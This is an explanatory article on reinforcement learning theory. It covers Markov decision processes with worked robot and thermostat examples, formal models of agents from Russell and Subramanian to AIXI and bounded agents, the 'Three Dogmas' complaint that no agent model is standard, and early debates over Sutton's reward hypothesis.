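# Whether reinforcement learning has a mathematical definition of agency, and the critique of the reward hypothesis

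## Agent, environment and reward in the standard mathematics

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from the consequences of its own actions. The agent tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without anyone showing it the right answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots, to choose which advertisement a web page displays and to fine-tune large language models. Its central mathematical object, the Markov decision process, came out of operations research in the 1950s. Since the 1990s researchers have asked what an agent is in this mathematics, and their answers depend on exact definitions.

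### The loop of action and observation

At each time step, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) draw this loop as two boxes, labelled "Agent" and "Environment", connected by arrows.

Sutton and Barto put everything that the agent cannot change at will in the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton, so the line between agent and environment is usually not the surface of a body. They also place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task. Murphy's book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), includes a version of the diagram in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal. In an exercise on where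 to draw the line, Sutton and Barto suggest that a driver's actions could be presses on the accelerator, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give a very general version of the loop, which rests on three definitions:

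- An *interface* is a pair $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O})$: the set of actions the agent can send and the set of observations it can receive. There must be at least two actions, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to choose.
- A *history* is a finite sequence of actions and observations, $h_t = a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t$. The set of all histories, including the empty one, is $\mathcal{H}$.
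- An *environment* is a function $e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$, where $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ is the set of probability distributions over observations. Feed in the history so far and the latest action, and out comes a probability for each possible next observation.

A keypad lock with the code 3-1-4 shows why the whole history goes in. The actions are the ten digits and the observations are "locked" and "open". Pressing 4 opens the door if the last two presses were 3 and 1, and otherwise does nothing, yet the display reads "locked" beforehand in both cases. The latest observation is not enough to predict what the lock will do. The history is. (An agent, in the same framework, is a function running the other way, from histories to probabilities of actions.)

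### Markov decision processes

Functions of whole histories are awkward to compute with, because the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Most of the theory therefore assumes that a compact summary of the past, the state, is enough. In the notation of the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, a finite Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$, where

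- $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ a finite set of actions,
- $P_a(s, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$,
- $r_a(s)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$,
- $\gamma$ is the discount, a number with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

The word "Markov" refers to the second item, and means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto read this as a restriction on what counts as a state. The keypad lock, for example, is not an MDP if the state is just the display, but it is one if the state also records how much of the code has been entered correctly. In the extreme case, the state can be the entire history, which is why Murphy can make the Markov assumption without loss of generality. The agent then never visits the same state twice.

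Two variants of the MDP are common. A bandit, named after the slot machine, has a single state, so an action affects only the immediate reward. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives an observation, possibly a noisy one, instead of the state, so good choices may depend on the whole history or on a probability distribution over the hidden states.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may consult the whole history. A memoryless policy consults only the current state and assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action, and a deterministic one always picks the same action in the same state. Running a policy from state $s$ produces a random sequence of states $S_0, S_1, \dots$ and actions $A_0, A_1, \dots$, and the *value* of the policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards along the way:

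$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{A_t}(S_t) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

The reward is supposed to express what the designer wants and to leave the method to the agent. For a maze, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of −1 for every step before the exit. For chess, they suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, with no bonus for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might take pieces and lose the game.

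The discount keeps the infinite sum finite, provided the rewards are bounded, and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a prize of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and about 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The discount doesn't have to be constant, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, let it depend on the step just taken. A discount of 0 at some step then excludes all later rewards, as the end of a game does, and a discount of 1 throughout gives a plain sum of the rewards.

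### A worked example

Sutton and Barto illustrate MDPs with a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A simplified version has two states, high and low charge, and two actions, search and recharge. Searching on a high battery collects 5 cans on average, at one unit of reward per can, and leaves the battery high half the time and low the other half. When the robot searches on a low battery, half the time it collects its average of 5 cans and the battery stays low. The other half, the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. The expected reward for searching on a low battery is $\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-3) = 1$.

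| State | Action | Expected reward | Chance that next state is high | Chance that next state is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| high | recharge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| low | search | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| low | recharge | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Computing a value does not require adding up infinitely many terms. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state (this is the Bellman equation), so a memoryless policy gives one linear equation per state. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reckless policy that always searches, and write $v_H$ and $v_L$ for the values of the two states:

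$$v_H = 5 + 0.9\,(0.5\,v_H + 0.5\,v_L), \qquad v_L = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5\,v_H + 0.5\,v_L).$$

The brackets are identical, so $v_H$ is 4 more than $v_L$. Averaging the two equations gives $m = 3 + 0.9m$, where $m$ is the mean of the two values. Therefore $m = 30$, $v_H = 32$ and $v_L = 28$.

A cautious policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The second equation then becomes $v_L = 0.9\,v_H$. Substituting this into the first gives $v_H = 5 + 0.855\,v_H$, so $v_H = 5/0.145 \approx 34.5$ and $v_L \approx 31.0$. The cautious policy is better from both states, although it means missing an expected reward of 1 every time the battery runs low.

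That verdict depends on the discount:

| Discount | Reckless: value of high, low | Cautious: value of high, low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.75, 1.75 | 5.68, 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 8, 8 − 4 = 4 | 8, 4 |
| 0.9 | 32, 28 | 34.5, 31.0 |

At a discount of 0.5 the two policies tie exactly, and below that the reckless one does better. The office and the battery are the same in every row. As Murphy points out, the designer chooses the discount as well as the reward.

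### The existence of an optimal policy

The robot has only four deterministic memoryless policies, but infinitely many others that randomise or depend on the history. A classical result, which goes back to Richard Bellman and David Blackwell in the 1950s and 1960s, is that every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic, memoryless policy whose value from every starting state is at least as high as that of any other policy. The robot therefore can't do better than the best of those four policies by randomising or using memory.

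The proof in *The Fundamental Theorem* has two parts. Write $v^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can approach from state $s$. It satisfies

$$v^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r_a(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, v^*(s') \Big\}.$$

A policy is *greedy* if in each state it picks an action that attains this maximum. The first part of the proof applies the one-step equation repeatedly to show that a greedy policy does at least as well in every state as any memoryless policy. The second part extends this to policies that use the history. For a given policy and starting state, each pair of state and action has a total, which is the sum over time steps of the discounted probability of meeting that pair. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these totals. For any policy that uses the history, some memoryless policy has the same totals and therefore the same value, so using the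 history cannot improve on the best memoryless policy.

Comparing every policy to find the best one is impractical in all but small problems, because even 100 states with two actions each allow $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$. Dynamic programming avoids this by estimating the value of each state and repeatedly updating the estimates. One such method, value iteration, starts with an estimate of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation above. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. For the robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first sweep gives 5 for high and 1 for low, with searching best in both. In the second sweep, searching on a low battery scores $1 + 0.9 \cdot 3 = 3.7$ and recharging scores $0.9 \cdot 5 = 4.5$. Recharging remains the better action on a low battery in every later sweep, so the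 cautious policy is optimal.

All this requires knowing $P$ and $r$. A learning agent usually does not know them and has to work from experience. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it slightly after every step. Murphy explains that in a finite MDP the estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate.

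### Preferences and lotteries

An MDP comes with its reward already in place. To ask where the numbers come from, researchers borrow two notions from decision theory.

A *preference relation* is a person's ranking of options, where $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$. If $B \succsim A$ also holds, the person is indifferent between them; if not, the person strictly prefers $A$. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a gamble with a 50% chance of paying \$100, a 20% chance of paying \$200 and a 30% chance of paying \$300.

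A ranking gives only the order of an agent's preferences, but lotteries can also measure their relative strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds varied until the traveller is indifferent. In the example, this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, so on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes, which is a substantial assumption that holds only under further conditions.

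A policy running in an environment also produces a lottery whose outcomes are histories. If the robot starts with a high battery and takes two steps, the reckless policy has four possible histories, each with probability 1/4. In one of them (search, low, search, high), the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. The cautious policy has three possible histories. In two of them, each with probability 1/4, the first search leaves the battery high and the robot searches again. In the third, with probability 1/2, the first search leaves the battery low and the robot recharges. An office manager who wants to avoid rescues can prefer the cautious policy's lottery without assigning any numerical values. Bowling and colleagues formalize a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories.

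### Three questions

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that habit has settled three matters which the field ought to examine.

The box labelled "Agent" does not correspond to any of the five components of an MDP, and a policy appears only as the solution to the problem. A function from histories to actions may well describe precisely how an agent behaves, but a vending machine has such a function too. Describing an agent's behaviour mathematically therefore leaves open whether mathematics can pick out which systems are agents.

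A finite MDP has an optimal policy, and an agent that has found it can stop learning without loss. The goal of learning is less clear when the world is too large for the agent to reach such a policy, or when the agent does best by continuing to adapt.

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal is a reward, or at least can be well thought of as one. The office manager ranked histories before there were any numbers, and it remains to be seen which rankings of that kind can be reproduced by choosing a reward and a discount.

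## Formal models of the agent since 1994, and the complaint that none is standard

Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of the agent for more than thirty years. Most start with a rule that maps the agent's observations so far to its next action. They differ mainly in what they add about the mechanism that implements the rule.

### Agent functions and agent programs

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1994), begin with behaviour. An agent, for them, is a physical entity "that we wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions", and they leave open whether it thinks at all. They describe it by an *agent function*,

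$$f : \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A},$$

which maps the sequence of observations up to time $t$ to the action at time $t$. Their function is deterministic, while later authors let it return probabilities.

An agent function is like a table of responses, and a given machine may be too slow to produce them. Russell and Subramanian therefore describe the inside of the agent as well. An *architecture* $M$ is a machine that runs a program one time step at a time:

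$$M(l, i, o) = (i', a).$$

A machine $M$ takes a program $l$ from the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs it can run, the current internal state $i$ and the latest observation $o$, and returns a new internal state $i'$ and an action $a$. If the program is still calculating when the step ends, the action may be null, meaning the agent does nothing. Every program $l$ run on $M$ thus produces an agent function, written $Agent(l, M)$, but many agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. Even a computable agent function may have no such program, because computability sets no time limit and an agent has to act on time.

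This changes what it means for an agent to be as good as possible. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average utility that program $l$ on machine $M$ earns over a set $\mathbf{E}$ of possible environments, by a utility function that the designer supplies. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, whether or not any machine can produce it. A *bounded-optimal* agent has the best program for its machine:

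$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Russell and Subramanian claim that no program can be perfectly rational in tournament chess, because no computer can work out the best move before its clock runs down. A bounded-optimal program does exist, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has a finite number of possible programs, $2^{2^{26}}$, and at least one of them must have the best expected score.

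Russell and Subramanian also work through the example of a mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter and route it before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn an average utility of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 per letter. They prove that, with a known deadline, the sorter should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If letters arrive every 6 seconds, that is the 5-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best choice, though the letters and the utilities are the same.

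The theory gives a standard for good programs but no test for which physical entities are agents, because that depends on how someone wants to view them.

### AIXI

Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), set out to define the most intelligent agent possible, one that could cope with any computable environment without knowing in advance which one it was in. The model is now called AIXI, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which amounts to this:

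$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big] \sum_{q \in Q(h)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the observation and reward at step $i$, and $Q(h)$ for the programs that fit the complete sequence $h$ of actions, observations and rewards up to step $m$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer, and each is a hypothesis about the environment. Given the agent's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. A program that contradicts the history so far drops out. The rest get a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more.
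- The square bracket is the total reward from the current step $k$ to the last step $m$ of the agent's life.
- The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and pick the best action at every step from now on.

Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, the action "left" earns 1. The action "right" earns 0 if the shorter program is correct and 4 if the longer one is. On its last step AIXI goes left, because going right earns only 0.8 on average. With two steps remaining, going left twice earns 2. Going right first shows which program is correct, so the agent can choose the better action on the second step. That earns $0.8 \cdot (0 + 1) + 0.2 \cdot (4 + 4) = 2.4$ on average, so AIXI goes right. It explores when doing so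 increases its expected total reward, without a separate rule for exploration.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter calls it limit-computable, meaning a program can approach the right action through successively better approximations but can never confirm that it has found it. He also defined a version with limits on time and program length, but it must run every program within the length limit at every step, and the number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit. Cruder approximations have learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

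AIXI is also modeled as separate from the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes this objection to traditional models of rational action in general. In AIXI the separation follows from the definition. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of those environments can contain it.

### Agent state

AIXI remembers everything, which a real program cannot do. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give the agent a state $X_t$ that holds everything it retains from its history:

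$$X_t = g(X_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t, U_t).$$

The new state depends on the old state, the latest action and observation, and a random input $U_t$. The state of an MDP describes the environment, whereas this one describes the agent. Dong and colleagues divide it into three parts, and credit the division to Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*:

- The *aleatoric state* summarizes the agent's current situation.
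- The *epistemic state* holds its knowledge about the environment.
- The *algorithmic state* holds anything else, such as a clock reading or a random number that the agent has generated.

Lu and colleagues' running example is DQN, a program that learned to play arcade games from screen images. Its neural network estimates the value of each joystick action from the last few images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network using a store of recent experience. The last few images naturally count as DQN's aleatoric state, and the network's weights and the stored experience as its epistemic state.

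An agent's state can be far simpler than its environment. Dong and colleagues simulate a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 per time step and always takes one step, while slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Slow service also hurts the station's reputation, and so the arrival rate, which depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The agent's aleatoric state is a single bit recording whether a customer is present. An agent using a form of Q-learning still gradually raised its average profit towards the maximum of \$0.50 per step. Two simpler agents, which estimated from data whether faster service would be more profitable, never abandoned slow service.

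The equation for $X_t$ fits almost any program with a memory. The three-way division describes how popular designs work, but a system without one of the parts would still satisfy the equation. The designer still supplies the reward function.

### Sutton's common model

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looks for parts of an agent that psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and artificial intelligence already have in common. Sutton's rule is to take the intersection of the fields instead of the union, so a component needs a case for its relevance to many of them. Four components survive, all connected by a "subjective state" that summarizes the interaction so far:

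- *Perception* computes the new subjective state from the previous one, the last action and the latest observation.
- The *reactive policy* maps the subjective state to an action, quickly.
- The *value function* maps the subjective state to a number, the expected cumulative reward from there on.
- The *transition model* takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state.

In planning, the agent uses the transition model to simulate an action it has not taken, uses the value function to score the predicted result, and adjusts the reactive policy to favour actions that score well. Sutton describes all this in words and a diagram, without equations.

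Sutton acknowledges that the model has no explicit role for predicting observations other than reward, and no account of exploration or curiosity. Sutton also notes that learning has to take place in all four components, but describes it only for the reactive policy. The model leaves out a personal favourite of Sutton's, the sub-tasks that an agent sets for itself, because too few disciplines accept their importance. It is meant as a starting point, a standard design that researchers can refer to when describing their own.

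### The bounded agent, with an example

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, reduce the agent to very little. They write the agent function as $\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$, and call the agent a *bounded agent* if some tuple $(\mathcal{S}, s_0, \pi, u)$ produces the same probabilities:

$$\lambda(\cdot \mid h_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

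Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of agent states, $s_0$ is the starting state, $u$ is a rule for updating the state, and $\pi$ is a policy that chooses actions based on the current state. Computer scientists would call this a finite-state machine.

A thermostat needs only two states. Its observations are "cold", "mild" and "warm", and its actions are "heat" and "off". It should start heating when the room gets cold and carry on until the room is warm, so that it does not keep switching on and off around a single temperature. As a bounded agent, it looks like this:

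- $\mathcal{S} = \{\text{heating}, \text{resting}\}$ and $s_0 = \text{resting}$.
- $u$ moves to "heating" after "cold", moves to "resting" after "warm", and leaves the state alone after "mild".
- $\pi$ picks "heat" in the state "heating" and "off" in the state "resting".

The same thermostat as an agent function has no states:

$$\lambda(\text{heat} \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the last reading in } h \text{ other than “mild” was “cold”,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

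The two forms agree on every history, for example this one:

| Step | Latest observation | Agent state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | resting | off |
| 1 | mild | resting | off |
| 2 | cold | heating | heat |
| 3 | mild | heating | heat |
| 4 | warm | resting | off |
| 5 | mild | resting | off |

The thermostat needs at least two states because it responds to "mild" in two different ways. If an engineer added a counter that runs from 1 to 1,000 and doesn't affect the output, the machine would have 2,000 states but the same agent function, so the mechanism cannot be inferred from the function alone. In Sutton's terms, the thermostat has perception and a reactive policy, but no value function or transition model.

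The same definition covers learning, because the agent state includes everything in the agent's memory. When a program changes its network weights, it is updating its state. Abel and colleagues conclude that the definition covers every implemented agent, including DQN, provided the agent has no access to truly random bits.

### The complaint that no model is standard

In *Three Dogmas*, published the year after the bounded-agent paper, Abel and colleagues ask for at least one canonical mathematical model of an environment, and then for at least one of an agent. They find the first easy to name: the MDP, or a close relative such as the bandit. A researcher who adopts the MDP also gets its theorems, including the existence of an optimal policy, and a family of variants that isolate particular kinds of structure. They find no clear answer for agents. They attribute this difference to the *environment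 spotlight*, their term for researchers' habit of modeling environments carefully and treating the agent as a means of solving them.

Abel and colleagues reject Q-learning as the canonical agent because it is one procedure that an agent could run, whereas the MDP is a model of a broad family of problems. Using Q-learning as the model of agents would be like using a particular maze as the model of environments.

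They credit the point to "What is an agent?", a 2020 essay by one of them, Anna Harutyunyan. By their account, the essay argued that the field lacks a canonical model of an agent, and even a basic conceptual picture of one. Others had also noticed the gap before 2024. The bounded-agent paper described a "modeling imbalance" in reinforcement learning. In his lecture slides *Defining agency*, Baltieri (2023) joked that the field does not explain agency, and does so by not defining other concepts.

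Abel and colleagues argue that without a standard model of the agent, researchers struggle to distinguish "model-based" agents from "model-free" ones. Roughly, a model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, while a model-free agent, such as one using Q-learning, only learns which actions tend to bring reward. They note that researchers gave some precise definitions of the two families in 2006 and 2019. Behaviour alone cannot show which kind an agent is. One version of the can-collecting robot could plan with a table of transition probabilities, and another could learn action values by trial and error, but once both had found the optimal policy, an observer could not tell them apart. The difference is inside the agent, so defining it in general requires a general account of the agent's internals. Abel and colleagues see the same difficulty with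 the boundary between agent and environment and with the effects of limited resources.

They propose studying agents alongside environments, and looking for axioms that pick out important kinds of agent and for general laws that govern agents, "if they exist". The paper's second complaint is that researchers treat learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution, though learning can also be endless adaptation. Its third is that the reward hypothesis restricts goals to those that satisfy certain axioms, which some reasonable goals may violate.

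In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup argue that maximizing reward is not a sufficient principle once agents have to construct their own states. They add a principle of "coherence", a coupling between agent and environment, and leave its full technical development for later work.

### Behaviour without agency

Precise models of agents exist, so the complaint is weaker than it sounds if it means that the field has none. Dong and colleagues, Sutton and the bounded-agent paper all describe an agent that updates its state from its latest action and observation, and uses a rule to pick an action based on that state. Russell and Subramanian's machine had much the same structure in 1994. Abel and colleagues themselves accept that recent proposals agree on many aspects. The field lacks an agreed convention and a body of theorems about agents comparable to the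 one about MDPs.

The complaint is much stronger when it is about agency. Like the vending machine, the thermostat has an agent function, but few people would call it an agent in any demanding sense. Even a rock has an agent function once somebody decides what its inputs and outputs are. If the observations are "sun" and "shade" and the actions are "warm surface" and "cool surface", the rock's physics gives a probability for each action after any history. The keypad lock was an example of an environment, but if its actions are "locked" and "open" and its observations are the digits, the lock becomes the agent and the person pressing the keys becomes its environment.

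Requiring a finite memory doesn't exclude the thermostat, which needs only two states. Requiring a goal does little to exclude it either if any reward function counts as a goal. If the reward is 1 whenever the thermostat does what its wiring makes it do and 0 otherwise, the thermostat maximizes reward perfectly. A definition of agency would have to specify which goals can properly be ascribed to a system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that whether a system has it depends on a frame of reference.

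### Whether a trained policy is an agent

Practitioners use the word "agent" for both a program that learns and the policy that training produces. Suppose the can-collecting robot has learned its policy by Q-learning, and an engineer then switches the learning off. The robot would keep searching and recharging as before, but it would not adjust its policy if the battery wore out and searching became riskier.

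The frozen robot is still an agent under the formal definitions, because it still maps histories to actions. It seems not to be one under Sutton's model, because all four of the model's components must involve learning. But Sutton also describes a decision maker as something that acts with some autonomy, is sensitive to its input and purposefully affects its future input, and the frozen robot arguably fits that description.

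Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes carrying out a policy from generating one. Some software that manages clusters of computers applies corrections that a developer specified beforehand, so it only carries out a policy, however long it runs unattended. An agent built on a large general-purpose neural network can take a goal stated in ordinary language and work out a course of action that nobody wrote down. Foster concedes that learning systems complicate the distinction. A reinforcement learning agent can acquire behaviour that its designers did not anticipate, and the large neural network is a fixed function while in use. The system's course of action can still change while the network's weights are fixed, because the rest of the system's memory keeps changing and affects what it does next.

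Saying that only learners are agents also raises a mathematical difficulty. Dong and colleagues treat the entire agent, including its learning, as a single policy that depends on the whole history. Under this description a Q-learning program never changes, because it always assigns the same probabilities to its actions given the same history. Only the shorter rule that leads from its current situation to an action changes. Whether a system is learning therefore depends on which behaviours one counts as fixed, a choice that the 2023 definition of continual reinforcement learning makes explicit.

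Both answers have awkward consequences. A chess program stops being an agent when its training ends if only learners are agents, even though it plays just as well afterwards, while a thermostat counts as an agent if every fixed policy does.

### Replies to the complaint

The oldest reply is that general reinforcement learning, the tradition Hutter began, has always studied agents. Hutter wrote in 2012, long before *Three Dogmas*, that universal artificial intelligence, the theory behind AIXI, was the only general theory of learning agents. *Three Dogmas* acknowledges that this tradition studies reinforcement learning in the most general possible setting. The reply is right that an exact theory of an agent has existed since 2000. But AIXI is a single ideal agent, so it fails as a canonical model for the same reason Q-learning does. Hutter's broader notion of a system, anything with an input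 and an output stream, is general enough, but it also includes things that aren't agents, such as a rock.

Others would say that a behavioural description is enough. Russell and Subramanian start from behaviour because it lets them treat planning and reasoning as means of finding the right action, includes systems that act well without them, and leaves designers free to draw the boundaries between subsystems as they like. This is a serious position, and their theorems about the mail sorter show how much one can prove without a criterion of agency. But they had to bring in programs and machines to define bounded optimality, because the best feasible behaviour depends on the machine. That supports the milder version of the complaint, which is all that Abel and colleagues argue for, since they say they want to balance the behaviourist view and do not fully reject it.

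Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the complaint and look for an answer in biology. They treat agency as the root of all three problems and approach it by asking where rewards come from. In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward. In an animal, one can trace rewards to the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within safe limits, and those limits to evolution. But evolution presupposes things that already survive and replicate, so it can't explain how the first such things arose. Hamidi and Deacon therefore trace rewards ultimately to thermodynamics, and to systems that maintain themselves against the general tendency towards disorder.

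Hamidi and Deacon's minimal example of an agent is a hypothetical virus-like structure made of two chemical processes. In one, a set of molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would exhaust its materials and stop. When the two are combined, the container keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart, and the reactions supply the material for the container, so the structure can repair itself after damage and eventually reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon say that such a system acts on its own behalf, because it can succeed or fail at persisting whether or not an observer has assigned it a goal. A candle flame is also an ordered process, but it does not qualify because it burns through the wax that sustains it and then goes out.

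This criterion separates a bacterium from a rock and from a thermostat, which the agent function cannot do. It also excludes the reinforcement learning programs that prompted the question. Hamidi and Deacon accept this, writing that an agent whose reward comes from an engineer can hardly be said to have agency of its own. Someone who wants a theory of game-playing programs will see this as a change of subject. Hamidi and Deacon also admit that they have not shown how a process of this kind could start evolutionary dynamics in a brain, and that their minimal notion is necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency. They do not offer a formula comparable to the MDP, only the constraint that any future formula must describe an agent with a body and something at stake.

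Abel presented *Three Dogmas* to a journal club in March 2026. The organizer, Hadi, reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that Abel opened by comparing agency today to computation before Turing, a word that everybody uses and nobody has defined precisely. Abel showed the finite-state definition of a bounded agent only on a backup slide. Mark Ho, a coauthor of the paper, observed that MDPs give researchers a general space for reasoning about trade-offs across environments, and asked whether they could build a similar space for agents. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that representations such as theories and causal graphs let an agent compress a long history into a manageable state. She also doubted that adult introspection is the best guide to what agency is, and recommended studying children and other animals.

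Turing's definition of computation was powerful partly because it excluded something, which let him prove that no machine can solve certain problems. The agent function excludes nothing that has inputs and outputs. The bounded agent does exclude some behaviour. For example, a thermostat with finitely many states cannot heat exactly when cold readings have outnumbered warm ones since it was installed, because the surplus it has to remember can grow without limit. But this is a limit on finite machines in general, and it applies to a thermostat as much as to an animal.

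## The reward hypothesis and its first tests, 2004 to 2022

Sutton stated the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004. The computer scientist Michael Littman gave an online lecture about it in 2017, and Bowling and colleagues cite both, along with the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, as the places where it appears. The hypothesis is one sentence long, and most of the later argument is about how to read its four parts:

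- "all of what we mean by goals and purposes": the claim covers every goal, including goals outside games and engineering.
- "can be well thought of as": a goal doesn't have to start out as a reward, as long as some reward describes it adequately.
- "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum": what counts is the average total, and not, for example, the worst case or the largest single payment.
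- "of a received scalar signal (reward)": the total is made up of single numbers, which the agent receives one at a time.

If the reward hypothesis is true, researchers have a reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning. Bowling and colleagues combine the hypothesis with a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If both are right, solving reinforcement learning in full generality would also solve artificial intelligence. That inference would fail if there were a reasonable goal that no reward could capture.

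Nobody can prove or refute the sentence as it stands, because "goal" and "well thought of" have no mathematical definition. Each test below starts from a definition of these terms, and the result depends heavily on the definition chosen.

### "Reward is enough"

Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a different claim. It proposes that maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. For instance, a squirrel that maximizes its survival time would need perception, memory and some understanding of other squirrels, and would acquire them because they help it survive.

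The 2004 hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, and the 2021 hypothesis is about where intelligence comes from. Either could be true without the other. A squirrel that maximizes survival might become intelligent even if some other goals can't be written as rewards. And if every goal can be written as a reward, it might still be true that no agent ever learns language by maximizing one.

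*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), is the main published reply. It accepts that maximizing a single number could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argues that an intelligent agent has several conflicting objectives and needs a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that no weights would make an agent choose some compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can choose a route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one that scores 0 and 10, or one that scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so the robot never chooses the compromise.

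The example rules out weighted sums but not other scalar rewards, since a reward of 1 for the compromise and 0 for the other routes would work. Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adjust quickly when its owner's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only received one combined number has no record of what went into it. They also consider it too dangerous to build a very capable AI system with a single reward, even if that would work.

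### When the goal is one fixed policy

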